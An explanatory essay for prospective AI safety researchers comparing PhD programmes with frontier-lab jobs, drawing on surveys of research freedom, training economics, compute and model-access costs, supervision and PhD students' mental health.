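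In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for jobs, and found that they differed enormously in how much they valued publishing. Some would not give it up for almost any salary, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up without extra pay.

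In *The Price of Silence*, an earlier version of the research covering 1,400 life scientists, Sauermann and Roach asked people for the lowest salary they would accept from companies that differed only in their publishing rules. This shows the whole range of preferences, while Stern's method gives an average. But the jobs were hypothetical, and people might choose differently when given a real offer.

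The two results are compatible because a company that restricts publishing can hire people who don't mind, and may not have to pay them extra. But Sauermann and Roach found that candidates who thought they were very able, or who had trained at top institutions, wanted more money than other candidates to give up publishing. They also cost more to hire for jobs that let them publish.

If a lab's current staff say they feel free, applicants should be careful about assuming they would feel the same. People who need to publish or choose their own problems may have turned the job down, so an applicant who cares more about these things than the staff do could be much less happy there.

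*A multidimensional view of industrial and academic science* (Sauermann and Stephan, 2011) provides some evidence of this sorting. It uses a 2003 survey of 5,018 research-active life and physical scientists with PhDs in the United States. In universities, 78 percent were very satisfied with their independence, compared with 51 percent in industry. But academics also cared more about independence. Even among scientists who had finished their PhDs within the past three years, 74 percent of those in academia and 60 percent of those in industry called it very important. These recent graduates had spent little time in their jobs, so many probably held these views before they chose a sector.

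Half of the industry scientists were very satisfied with their independence, and more than a fifth of the academics were not. Scientists in larger companies were less satisfied, as were academics at less research-intensive universities.

Freedom explains only part of the pay gap between the sectors. *How much does it cost to be a scientist?* (2016) estimated the gap between academic and industrial scientists at 28 percent, which fell to 13 percent after adjusting for personal characteristics and for who chooses each sector. Both figures are far smaller than the gap between a PhD stipend and a frontier lab salary, so most of that gap must have other causes.

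### Who pays for training

Companies often teach engineering well, but the economist Gary Becker's 1964 theory of training suggests that whether they have a reason to teach someone to become a research lead depends on who else could use the skill. *Beyond Becker* (Acemoglu and Pischke, 1999) explains his distinction between general skills, which are also useful to other employers, and specific skills, which are useful only in the current job.

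Suppose a lab spends $20,000 teaching an engineer something that makes them worth $30,000 a year more to any lab. Competitors will offer the engineer $30,000 a year more, and the lab must match the offer or lose the engineer. Either way, it can't recover the $20,000. In a fully competitive market, companies therefore never pay for general training, which is equally useful to other employers. Employees pay for it themselves, usually by accepting low wages while they learn. Companies will share the cost of training specific to their own work because competitors have no use for it.

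A skill can be general even if only one industry uses it. Acemoglu and Pischke give the example of operating a printing machine, which is of little use outside printing but valuable to many printing firms. By the same reasoning, knowing how to train a very large language model is a general skill as long as several labs want it, while knowing one company's internal software is mostly specific to that company.

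A PhD fits Becker's theory quite well, since students accept low pay for several years while they learn skills they can take anywhere. Frontier labs also fit it when they hire experienced people, because someone else has already paid for the training.

But companies often pay for general training. Acemoglu and Pischke's best example is the German apprenticeship system, in which companies follow a set curriculum and apprentices take an external exam. In 1991, the average company spent about 18,000 marks a year more on each apprentice than the apprentice produced, or about 6,000 marks excluding the cost of part-time trainers. Even under assumptions chosen to keep the estimate low, companies with 500 or more employees lost about 7,500 marks a year on each apprentice.

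Companies can afford to pay for general training when it raises a worker's output by more than it raises their wage. This may happen because changing jobs is difficult or because other employers cannot see what the worker has learned. If training made an engineer's work worth $30,000 more a year but competitors offered only $10,000 more, the lab could match that offer and keep the other $20,000. Acemoglu and Pischke's *The Structure of Wages and Investment in General Training* describes such skills as general in principle but specific in practice.

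Applying this to AI labs takes some guesswork. Research that a lab keeps secret is hard for other employers to judge, so the lab has more reason to train people to do it. Publications let competitors see how good someone is, which helps the employee but makes the training a riskier investment for the lab. Publishing therefore matters to applicants who want to be able to move to another employer, even if they don't enjoy writing papers.

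Research taste is probably the hardest skill for a company to justify teaching, because it takes years to learn and is valuable to every other lab. This supports Gleave's view of managers' incentives. But labs also need future leads, and a company that expects its researchers to stay may decide that teaching them is worth the risk that some will leave.

The Anthropic Fellows Program doesn't fit easily with Becker's argument that firms in competitive labour markets won't pay for training that is useful to other employers. Anthropic pays its fellows even though they work largely outside its internal systems, which means much of what they learn must be useful elsewhere. Anthropic may see the programme as a way to find good employees, or it may want more people to do safety research wherever they end up working.

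### How well the theory fits AI safety

Aghion and colleagues measure the value of research by the money it eventually makes. Safety research may prevent serious harm without making much money for the company that pays for it. Suppose the four-stage project above is worth 100 to society, but a company could earn only 5 from it. The company would make a small profit on the last stage (0.4 × 5 − 1.8 = 0.2) but lose money on stage 3, so it would take on the project only at the last stage.

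This is close to the traditional argument for public funding of research, which Aghion and colleagues deliberately set aside. It suggests that companies will direct safety researchers towards work that also improves products, such as making a model harder to trick. Someone whose chosen problem has no commercial use should expect α to be low on many company teams. But if Wehner is right that academics choose problems because they will make popular papers, their free choices will often miss what matters for safety.

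Many people at frontier labs care about safety, which changes the calculation in the companies' favour. If scientists mind directed work much less, so that z is 1 instead of 4, the company's wage in the example falls from 1.8 to 0.6. The company can then profitably run all four stages, and the project is worth about 1.59 instead of 0.66. Aghion and colleagues cite earlier research arguing that companies with a narrow focus can pay less because employees trust them to keep pursuing shared goals. Frontier labs pay very well, but they compete for the same people, so their salaries could still include this kind of discount. Commitment to safety can also raise z, because a researcher who joined to work on alignment may mind a move to product work far more than an ordinary engineer would.

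Wages are almost the only cost in the economic model, whereas AI experiments also need compute. A university without enough compute is less likely to succeed. In the original example, the university's first stage stops being worthwhile if its chance of success, p, falls from 0.4 to below about 0.09. University research might still be worthwhile for an idea that researchers can test on a small AI model, but probably not for one that requires training a frontier model.

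The model fits PhD students worst on freedom, because the academic scientists in it choose their own projects. That describes a tenured professor much better than a first-year student. Sauermann and Stephan surveyed only people who already had PhDs and left out postdocs, so their 78 percent figure does not describe students either. They also note that funders constrain what academics can study. A professor with a grant for one topic may have to direct students almost as firmly as a manager would.

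Suppose a student's supervisor insists on the grant's topic, and there is a 40 percent chance that the student would have chosen it. If z is the loss from doing unwanted work, the student's expected loss is 0.6z. Now suppose an employee joins a lab team whose work has an 80 percent chance of matching the employee's own choice, and the manager steps in half the time. The employee's expected loss is 0.5 × 0.2z, or 0.1z. If both dislike unwanted work equally, the student loses six times as much from being directed, and earns less.

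## Surveys of computing power and access to models

Freedom to choose a problem is less useful to a researcher who lacks the resources to run the experiment. Several surveys show how much compute academics have, but they mostly count GPUs, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. A safety researcher may also need money to use commercial models, and some projects require a model's weights (its parameters) or a model that its developer has not released. A student can have plenty of one of these resources and none of another.

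### GPUs at universities

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. About 60 percent were PhD students. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and some could use four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. Only 15 percent had any budget for renting computers online. Buying was usually cheaper than renting. A machine with eight A100 data-centre GPUs cost less than $200,000 to own but about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years.

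Two-thirds of respondents rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster (a set of computers that many researchers share) at 3 out of 5 or lower. One said the wait for GPUs could reach two or three days, and another said it was much longer before deadlines. However, the researchers found their respondents through word of mouth, Twitter and academic chat groups, and people unhappy with their compute may have been more likely to respond.

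Khandelwal and colleagues also estimated how long it would take to train models on such hardware. They timed a few steps of the published training recipes for several models on different GPUs, then multiplied by the number of steps in the full recipe. With default settings, training Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion parameters, would take 41 days on four A100s. The best combination of techniques for saving time and memory would reduce this to 18 days, or 72 GPU-days. Pythia's developers had used 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days.

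| Size of Pythia model (parameters) | Days on four RTX 3090s | Days on four A100s | Days on four H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 410 million | 35 | 12 | 6 |
| 1 billion | 77 | 18 | 8 |
| 2.8 billion | 485 | 71 | 31 |
| 6.9 billion | 1,769 | 170 | 69 |

The RTX 3090 is a desktop card that cost about $1,300 at the time, while an A100 cost about $19,000. Only a tenth of respondents could use H100s, which were then the newest.

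These times are for a single training run, and most experiments need several. Suppose a student wants to know whether removing violent text from the training data makes a billion-parameter model safer. Three runs with the text and three without it, to allow for chance differences, would take 108 days on four A100s. The same study with a 6.9-billion-parameter model would take almost three years.

But most academics start from a model that someone else trained. Between 70 and 80 percent of respondents used their GPUs for tasks such as running models, training small ones and fine-tuning (training an existing model further). Only 17 percent did pre-training (training a model from scratch on a large body of data) for models with fewer than a billion parameters.

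Running a model takes much less memory than training it. Each weight normally takes up two bytes, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes and fits on one RTX 3090, which has 24 gigabytes of memory. Standard training methods store several other numbers for every weight and need roughly 16 bytes per weight, or 112 gigabytes for the same model, which is more than the 80 gigabytes on one A100. Four A100s could run a model with perhaps 150 billion parameters, but they couldn't train it in the standard way. Fine-tuning can take much less memory if the researcher adds a small set of new weights and trains only those.

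### Whether compute is the main constraint

*Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) is a survey of more than 500 AI researchers for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. Respondents were more concerned about shortages of talent and data than about compute, and academics and industry researchers gave similar answers. People who already used a lot of compute were the exception, and they wanted more.

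These results don't necessarily conflict with the complaints about clusters. A student may dislike the queue for GPUs and still need a good collaborator more. People also choose projects that fit the compute they have, so someone who gave up on large models years ago may no longer feel short of it. Heavy users have picked topics where a bigger experiment is usually the obvious next step.

Lee and colleagues (2023) surveyed 312 people working on language technology and found strong inequality in access to compute, including among people in the same sector. An applicant may therefore learn little about a particular research group from an average for all academics.

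These surveys are now old, but people still use them. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, November 2026) reviewed the problem and relied on the 2024 figure of about four GPUs. More recent evidence comes mostly from what researchers report in their papers.

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of 229 first authors at 118 institutions and 5,889 conference papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. The median accepted paper used four GPUs. Only pre-training studies used significantly more GPUs than other studies.

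Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, analysed 13,921 papers from three leading language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count, only 11.7 percent reported nine or more. The median paper's reported computing capacity rose almost fourteenfold over the period, to the equivalent of about four A100s by 2025, mainly because researchers had newer chips and more researchers used three to eight at once.

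Papers probably understate how much computing power researchers use. Hao and colleagues could compare the GPU counts in 140 papers with the first authors' own figures, and in 46 percent of cases the author had used more GPUs than the paper listed. The authors probably used some of the extra GPUs for experiments they left out of the papers. Papers also leave out projects that researchers never attempted because they lacked compute.

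A student with few GPUs can still do influential work. Chen and colleagues found that the fifth of papers with the most computing capacity had at least 84 percent of all reported capacity each year from 2020 to 2023, but received no more than 32 percent of the citations. After adjusting for factors such as year and conference, they found that a tenfold increase in capacity was associated with a rise of about 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking. On average, a paper that used 80 GPUs would rank only slightly above a similar one that used eight of the same kind.

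However, that ranking compares papers on the same topic, so it doesn't measure what is lost when researchers can't work on a topic at all, and a highly cited paper may do nothing for safety.

In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found that purely academic teams had become less common in research that needs a lot of compute, especially research on foundation models. They worried that universities would become less able to scrutinise what companies build. Allen and Taufer report that industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, and that the research organisation Epoch AI identified none from universities.

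### Differences between universities

Comparisons of academia with industry can group together academics with very different access to computing power. A professor at an American liberal arts college told Khandelwal and colleagues that the college had no cluster, just four RTX 3090s in a desktop computer, while a Swiss respondent was expecting a national system with 10,000 H100s for all the country's universities.

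Students can't always use their university's computing cluster. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) found that 55 of 64 German universities ran at least one cluster. But of the 87 clusters at German universities and colleges, ten were open only to particular research groups, twelve generally required a proposal reviewed by other scientists, and nine required only a simple request. Waiting for reviewers might be reasonable for a three-year project, but it seriously hinders a student who wants to test an idea within a week.

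Students also have to share GPUs. According to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025), Australian institutions have an average of 355 GPUs for every 1,000 active users, enough for fewer than 90 of them to run four each at the same time. Many users in other sciences may rarely need a GPU, so a machine learning student could get more GPU time than this average suggests, except perhaps in the weeks before a big conference deadline.

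In the United States, the gap in research spending between the richest and poorest computing departments is growing. Allen and Taufer report that annual spending at the 90th percentile of 57 departments rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the latest year, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles hardly changed. Some of that money presumably pays for GPUs, though the figures cover all research costs.

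Access to GPUs can also depend on the supervisor, even within one university. One professor may own a machine that three students share, while another sends everyone to the university's queue. Applicants can ask current students how many GPUs they used for their last paper, how long they waited for them and who decides who gets them when two people need them at once.

### What OpenAI's researchers spend on AI

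Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with little supervision. Researchers who use them heavily can run up large bills that a count of GPUs leaves out.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) values its researchers' use of agents at API prices, the prices outside customers pay to use the company's models through its programming interface. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth.

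OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, put the median for October at $2,400 a day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers used up to $23,000 a day. The rise from $600 to $2,400 is two doublings, a pace similar to the one Emberson describes in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

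At October's rate, the median researcher would use $552,000 worth of AI in a working year of 230 days. That is more than nine times Stanford's minimum pay for a PhD student, and more than the top salary in OpenAI's advertisement for alignment researchers. The same amount would buy six machines with four A100s each, at the 2024 price of about $85,000 per machine.

OpenAI probably pays less than the $552,000, because it runs its own models and does not have to pay the prices it charges. The figure also doesn't match the median researcher's use in 2026, which was modest in January and grew quickly. If use keeps growing, the figure will be too low for 2027.

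OpenAI calls everyone in its research organisation a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Its September figures cover most use. It does not give a separate figure for safety researchers, who might use less than the median if they spend more time reading and thinking, or more if they run many automated tests.

High spending also doesn't prove that the agents are worth the money. OpenAI's researchers presumably don't pay for the agents, so they have little reason to stop adding them when the benefit becomes small. Some complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI, and the agents still fail at many of their tasks. Even so, in a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40 percent of their team's staff for three months of access to frontier agents.

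A student probably doesn't need to match this spending to get much of the benefit. Spending $20 a day on AI would come to $4,600 over 230 days, which is a lot to take out of a stipend but manageable for many research grants. If the student saves agents for the tasks agents do best, the first $20 a day should be worth far more than the last $20 of $2,400.

But agents can't replace GPUs. If an agent writes the code for an experiment in an hour instead of a week, an 18-day training run still takes 18 days. OpenAI expects that compute may limit research more as other bottlenecks shrink, and a student with four GPUs might run into that limit sooner. The $2,400 also excludes the compute for the experiments themselves, so the full gap between an OpenAI researcher and a student is wider than these figures suggest.

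### What different safety topics need

Someone who already knows which topic they want to study can look past the overall gap and ask which resources that topic requires.

| Topic | GPUs | Paid model use | Weights or unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | None | Optional | Neither |
| Interpretability of small models | One to eight | Optional | Open weights |
| Benchmarks for released models | Few or none | Essential | Neither |
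| Safety techniques tested on small models | One to eight | Sometimes | Open weights |
| Effects of pre-training data on large models | Hundreds or more | Optional | The researcher's own model, or a developer's help |
| Tests of a model before its release | Few or none | Usually free to insiders | The unreleased model |
| Interpretability of a closed frontier model | Many | Optional | The developer's weights |

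Researchers who are short of GPUs cannot study some questions at all, such as whether a safety technique that works on a small model still works on a model hundreds of times larger. The shortage limits interpretability research on small models much less. A student who wants to understand how a small model represents truth and falsehood may learn more from a hundred small experiments than from one large one.

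Benchmarking a commercial model takes few GPUs because the company that sells the model runs it on its own machines. The cost depends on the tasks. Suppose a student tests ten models on 500 questions and repeats each question five times. If one short answer costs 2 cents, the 25,000 answers cost $500. If each answer instead takes an agent an hour and costs $5, the same design costs $125,000. The student would have to use fewer models, tasks or repeats, which makes it harder to tell real differences from chance.

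Researchers can run an experiment like the one in the simulated office without access to the models' weights, because they only need to read what the models write and do. Interpretability researchers, however, have to record or change the activity inside a model, and commercial interfaces normally return little more than text. Students therefore use open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Hao and colleagues found that Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, was the most common choice in foundation model papers.

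Researchers can't answer every question about closed models by studying open-weight ones. Subliminal learning, for example, occurs only between models with the same base model. Outside researchers may not know whether two commercial models share one, so they can't predict whether the effect would occur between them.

Researchers generally need a job at the developer, or an agreement with it, to test unreleased models. This early access is probably the best practical argument for a lab job for someone who wants to catch dangerous abilities before a model's release.

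Employees can lose access too. In August 2026, OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities and restricted the model to more secure research environments. In the type of training OpenAI analysed, the share of GPUs working on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent over the following week. Researchers moved much of that compute to other models. A safety researcher who joined OpenAI to study its most capable model might have had to wait or work on a weaker one.

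A lab's total compute is also a poor measure of how much its safety researchers can use. Product teams compete for the same GPUs, and OpenAI reportedly failed to give one safety team the compute it had promised.

### What students can get now

American researchers can apply to ACCESS, a programme that shares out time on publicly funded computers. According to Allen and Taufer, ACCESS quickly approves small requests, which suit a first project, and puts large ones through competitive review. A second programme, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), supported about 900 research teams and educators in the first two and a half years of its pilot.

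The rules of both programmes may change during a five-year PhD that starts now. The current award for ACCESS ends in 2027. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $35 million in September 2026 for a centre that will run a permanent version of NAIRR, but the centre is still working out how that version will operate. Researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on national systems between 2014 and 2023, so these programmes have not done much to close the gap between rich and poor universities.

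When the NAIRR pilot began in January 2024, OpenAI pledged up to $1 million in model credits for research on safety, evaluation and the effects of AI on society. One OpenAI researcher spending at the median rate for October 2026 would use that up in less than two years. Anthropic has also given free credits directly to outside safety researchers, and in 2025 OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offered up to $1,000 per project. In the benchmark example, $1,000 would buy 50,000 short answers but only 200 attempts by an agent. Students who use these schemes depend on the company whose model they are testing, which can turn them down.

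Research grants can often pay for model use too. NSF lets applicants budget for computer services, which should include a commercial model if the project needs it, though the university's grants office has to agree. Under US federal rules, universities usually add overhead to services but not to expensive equipment. With overhead at 55 percent, $10,000 of model use would take $15,500 out of a grant, compared with $10,000 for a $10,000 share of a large GPU server.

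A professor who wrote a budget before coding agents became useful may have little money for them. New grants are also harder to win. Allen and Taufer report that NSF funded 19 percent of proposals in the 2025 financial year, down from 26 percent. A PhD applicant can ask whether the research group has a budget for model use, whether students need permission for each purchase, and what happened the last time someone ran out. A student with a personal scholarship can check whether it covers research costs or only living expenses.

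For many projects, downloading an open-weight model is the simplest solution. It costs nothing, and a saved copy won't change or disappear halfway through a study, as a commercial model might. The student still needs enough memory to run it. A model with a trillion parameters would take up about 2,000 gigabytes in the usual format, which would fill at least 25 A100s. Compressing the weights to a quarter of that size would reduce the number to about seven, but compression can change how the model behaves, which matters if the student is measuring its behaviour.

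Renting GPUs may make sense for one large experiment at the end of a project. A week with eight A100s would cost about $2,500 at the five-year rate Khandelwal and colleagues give, though short rentals usually cost more per day. A student could develop the method and find most of the mistakes on four GPUs, then rent the larger machine only once.

Fellowships and internships can also fill gaps, though fellows at Anthropic and OpenAI work largely outside the companies' internal systems. For someone who needs unreleased models, an internship on a team that uses them is therefore a better option. Before accepting, it is worth asking whether interns get the same access as permanent staff and can publish their results.

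## Studies of supervision, well-being and independence in PhD programmes

Gleave's case for a PhD depends on regular feedback from a good supervisor and the freedom to pursue one's own ideas. Surveys of thousands of PhD students suggest how many get both, and medical records provide evidence about their mental health. Nearly all of this research covers the sciences in general, without separate results for AI. A biologist may spend every day in a laboratory with colleagues, while a machine learning student can work from home for weeks, so the figures are only a rough guide to AI PhDs.

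### What PhD students report

The journal *Nature* surveys PhD students every two or three years. In the most recent survey, in May and June 2025, 3,785 students in 107 countries took part (Nature, *How money, politics and technology are redefining the PhD experience in 2025*, 2025). Three-quarters were satisfied with their PhD, up from 62 percent in 2022 and close to the levels of 2017 and 2019. *Charting the STEM PhD student landscape* (Powell, 2025) gives separate figures for the 568 respondents in the United States.

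| | All countries | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with the PhD overall | 75% | 78% |
| Satisfied with independence and flexibility | 78% | 85% |
| Satisfied with relationship with supervisor | 73% | 76% |
| Satisfied with guidance on research | 66% | 71% |
| Satisfied with pay and benefits | 47% | 48% |
| Experienced discrimination or harassment | 43% | 51% |

Half of the satisfied American students were only "moderately" satisfied. The respondents chose to take part, so they may be more or less happy than other students.

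The figures for independence look good for the PhD, but they don't show how many students chose their own topic. The question combined independence with flexibility, so a student who worked on a project from the supervisor's grant but could start at noon might have given a high rating.

About half of all respondents spent less than an hour a week with their supervisor. In the United States, 72 percent of these students were satisfied with their PhD, compared with 81 percent of those who had more time with their supervisor. The gap was wider when Nature asked whether the PhD had matched their expectations, with 49 percent of the first group and 65 percent of the second agreeing that it had.

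More meetings might make students happier, but unhappy students may also avoid their supervisors. The survey's standard of an hour a week is also stricter than Gleave's minimum of an hour every other week, so a student who has a good half-hour meeting every week meets Gleave's standard but counts as having little contact in the survey.

Some students would be better off seeing less of their supervisor. An editorial in Nature (2025) reports that students named their supervisor in about four in ten cases of bullying, and that only 28 percent of them felt able to report it without fear of reprisal. Complaining is risky because supervisors often decide when a thesis is ready and write the letters students need for their next job. The overall rate of discrimination and harassment was 20 percent in 2022, but Nature asked about bullying separately that year and offered fewer types of mistreatment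 to choose from, so the problem has not necessarily become worse.

In a survey published by HTU Graz, the student union at Graz University of Technology in Austria, 17% of PhD students were dissatisfied with their relationship with their supervisor. One in five women had experienced harassment, compared with one in 47 men, so a man who asks only male students about a research group could easily miss a serious problem.

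In Nature's 2019 survey of PhD students, almost a quarter said they would change their supervisor if they could start again, and 8 percent said they would not do a PhD at all, according to Times Higher Education.

In 2025, 86 percent of students were concerned about the rising cost of living. American students worried most about politics, which 64 percent named as a concern, partly because of cuts to research funding.

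Supervisors are also less helpful to students who plan to join a company afterwards. In the United States, 74 percent of students said their supervisor was open to their leaving academia, but only 38 percent said their supervisor had useful advice about it. Dementia Researcher's *PhD Career Support Is Failing to Keep Pace With Ambition* (2026) describes a more recent British report that found a similar lack of preparation. Machine learning professors may do better, since many have former students in industry.

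### Mental health

The best evidence on mental health comes from Sweden, where researchers can link university records to prescriptions. In *The Impact of PhD Studies on Mental Health*, Bergvall, Fernström and colleagues (2024) followed 20,085 people who started a PhD between 2006 and 2017. They matched each student with people of the same sex and age who had earned a master's degree in the same field and year but never started a PhD. They counted how many people in each group collected antidepressants, anti-anxiety drugs or sleeping pills each year.

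Before the PhD, the two groups collected this medication at similar rates. Once the PhD began, the rate among PhD students rose every year until the fifth, when it was 39.5 percent higher than in the year before they started, after allowing for the general rise in prescriptions. This means the PhD raised the rate by 2.5 percentage points, from about 6 percent. The rate fell after the fifth year, when most students finish, but was still above its starting level seven to ten years after the PhD began.

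Hospital admissions for mental disorders also rose, which is harder to explain by PhD students becoming more willing to see a doctor, because people in a crisis have less choice about seeking help. Graduating did not have a similar effect on the master's graduates, so leaving student life or moving to a new city is a less likely cause. Bergvall and colleagues can't rule out that people who choose PhDs are more sensitive to stress, though the PhD students' parents had used mental health care no more than the parents of the master's graduates.

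The increase appeared in the natural sciences and engineering, the broad fields closest to AI, but not in medicine and health. Bergvall and colleagues compare it with the effect of suddenly losing a parent. That raised the use of medication by 28 percent in the year of the death, and the effect had worn off by the second year after it. The death of a parent added 3 percentage points, slightly more than the PhD did. It produced a smaller percentage increase than the PhD only because more people in that group were already taking medication.

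Surveys give much higher rates. Bergvall and colleagues cite an analysis of 16 surveys with more than 23,000 PhD students, in which 24 percent had symptoms of depression and 17 percent symptoms of anxiety. In a Dutch Young Academy survey of nearly 2,000 academics, about 25 percent had moderate to severe depressive symptoms (Bergshoeff, 2026, *Kwart van academici kampt met depressieve of angstklachten*). The respondents ranged from PhD students to professors, and one of the survey's organisers said that postdocs and assistant professors seemed vulnerable too.

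Questionnaires pick up people who feel low or sleep badly, most of whom would not be diagnosed with depression. Prescription records include only those who collected medication, so they leave out students who had therapy instead or never asked for help.

Survey results also depend on who answers. Suppose 15 percent of students have symptoms of depression and are twice as likely as other students to fill in a questionnaire about mental health. About 26 percent of respondents will then have symptoms. The bias could go the other way if the most depressed students don't respond.

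The Swedish study is more useful for someone choosing between a PhD and a job because it compares PhD students with similar master's graduates who did something else. Most surveys can't show whether a student was already depressed before the PhD. But the master's graduates presumably had ordinary jobs, and a research job at a frontier lab may be more stressful.

Among students who took no medication in the year before their PhD, those who had taken it earlier were 2.84 times as likely to take it during the PhD as those who never had. Students with this history might also have been more likely to relapse in a demanding job, so it is more a reason to look carefully for a supportive supervisor or manager than a reason to avoid PhDs.

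### How long a computer science PhD takes

American universities awarded 1,772 doctorates in computer science in 2024, according to *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients*, a table from the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. The graduates' median age was 30, and their median time from starting the doctoral programme was 5.7 years. Measured from the start of any graduate study, the median was 6.8 years, because many had done a master's degree first.

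These figures cover only people who finished, so they can't show what share of students drop out. They may also make some departments look faster than they are. If five of ten students who start together finish in five years and the other five leave without a degree after seven, the median time to a degree is still five years.

A better question to ask a department is how many of the students who started eight years ago now have a PhD, and what the others are doing. In machine learning, some of the others will have left for well-paid jobs at companies, which they may regard as a success.

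### How much the supervisor matters

The students of famous scientists tend to do well, which may be because of the mentoring or because famous scientists can choose the best students. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, tried to separate these explanations using the careers of 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics.

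The researchers grouped mentors who looked nearly identical on 11 measures, including field, citations, number of students and university rank. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize. Of that mentor's students, the researchers studied only those who had graduated before the prize. The mentors in a group had similar reputations at the time, so they should have attracted equally good students. If the future prizewinner's students did better, it was probably because of something they had learned.

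The future prizewinners' students were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize and 4.4 times as likely to join the US National Academy of Sciences. These figures fell to 2.1 and 1.4 after adjustment for other differences, such as the student's citations and how much they published with their mentor. The adjusted figures could be too low, because a good mentor may be why a student's work gets cited.

They could also be too high. Students in a field often hear which professor has the most exciting ideas long before a prize committee notices, so the future prizewinners may have attracted better students. Ma and colleagues have some evidence against this. Both groups of students got first jobs at similarly ranked universities, and the future prizewinners' students had fewer citations for about the first ten years. The mentor's eventual prize may also have helped former students win prizes of their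 own. The results held for students who graduated at least ten years before the prize, but even they could have benefited from their mentor's fame later in their careers.

*Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) deals with selection better. When the Nazi government expelled mathematics professors from German universities, some departments lost several of their best people and others lost none, for reasons unrelated to their PhD students' talent. Waldinger used these losses to estimate the effect of faculty quality. A rise of one standard deviation in faculty quality (roughly the difference between an average department and one better than five-sixths of the rest) increased a student's chance of publishing their thesis in a top journal by 13 percentage points and their chance of becoming a full professor by 10 points.

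This is strong evidence that good researchers improve their students' careers as well as attracting good students. But it concerns whole departments, and mathematics in the 1930s differs greatly from experiments on language models. It also provides little evidence about whether a professor was a kind or attentive supervisor.

Simply having a mentor probably has much less effect than having an unusually good one. *Promoting professional identity, motivation, and persistence*, a study of women undergraduates in science, cites an analysis of 166 studies that compared students with and without mentors. It gives the correlation between having a mentor and academic success as 0.19, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and the correlation between having a mentor and dropping out as −0.11.

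*Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) analysed 18,856 biomedical researchers who had trained under both a PhD supervisor and a postdoctoral mentor, and found that the postdoctoral mentor mattered more to their success. The sample included only people who had gone on to a postdoc, so the worst supervisors' students may be missing from it. Still, a mediocre PhD supervisor doesn't have to ruin a career if the next mentor is good.

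Ma and colleagues also found that students were more successful if they worked on different topics from their mentor and wrote a smaller share of their papers with that mentor. This fits Gleave's view that future research leads should learn to disagree with their supervisor. But the share is calculated over a whole career. It is 100 percent for someone who writes five papers with a mentor and then leaves research, but only 5 percent for someone who goes on to write 95 more without the mentor. Success may therefore cause much of the apparent independence, so the result doesn't give a first-year student a good reason to work alone.

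### Independence in universities and companies

Sauermann and Stephan found that scientists in universities were more satisfied with their independence than those in companies. Among the academics, 78 percent were very satisfied. Nature's figure for PhD students is also 78 percent, but it seems to include the moderately satisfied. Many of the academics in Sauermann and Stephan's study were professors, who can turn down a project that a student would have to accept.

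A fairer test would be to ask first-year PhD students and newly hired company researchers the same questions, such as who proposed their current project and whether they could drop it. The answers would probably vary widely within both groups, since company teams also differ from one another.

In the Swedish records, PhD students employed by a company were 28 percent less likely to start psychiatric medication during the PhD than those employed by a university. Bergvall and colleagues suggest that university-employed students may worry more about finding a job afterwards. Companies may also have picked people who were already coping well. Both groups were writing a thesis, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary research jobs.

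A report described in Times Higher Education's *Academic-industry PhD students ‘face conflicting priorities’* (2026) found that misunderstandings between universities and their industry partners left students on joint PhDs in a "vulnerable position". Anyone considering a joint PhD should ask who decides when the company wants a product feature and the supervisor wants a paper.

### Checking a supervisor before joining

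When Nature asked students in 2025 what advice they would give to someone considering a PhD, the most common answer was to choose a good supervisor. A professor's publication list isn't enough to identify one. The mentors Ma and colleagues studied had similar records, but their students had very different careers.

Former students, especially those who left without a degree, are the best source on a prospective supervisor. Current students may be reluctant to criticise a supervisor whose recommendation they need. *Mental health, supervisory issues ‘taboo’ for PhD students* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that, according to researchers who studied anonymous social media posts, supervision is one of the subjects students feel unable to discuss publicly. A private call is therefore likely to reveal more than an email or a group lunch on a visit day. Professors usually list their successful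 graduates on their websites, but old copies of the same page in the Internet Archive can show who is no longer listed.

An applicant can then look for signs of how much freedom students have by comparing their theses with the professor's grants. Public databases, such as the US National Science Foundation's, list a professor's grants with a summary of each. Suppose a professor has two grants on making image classifiers more reliable and six recent students. If all six wrote theses on image classifiers, the professor may assign topics, but if two wrote about deception in language models, students can probably choose their own. Professors sometimes write grant applications around their students' ideas, though, so the applicant still needs to ask each student where the idea for their thesis came from.

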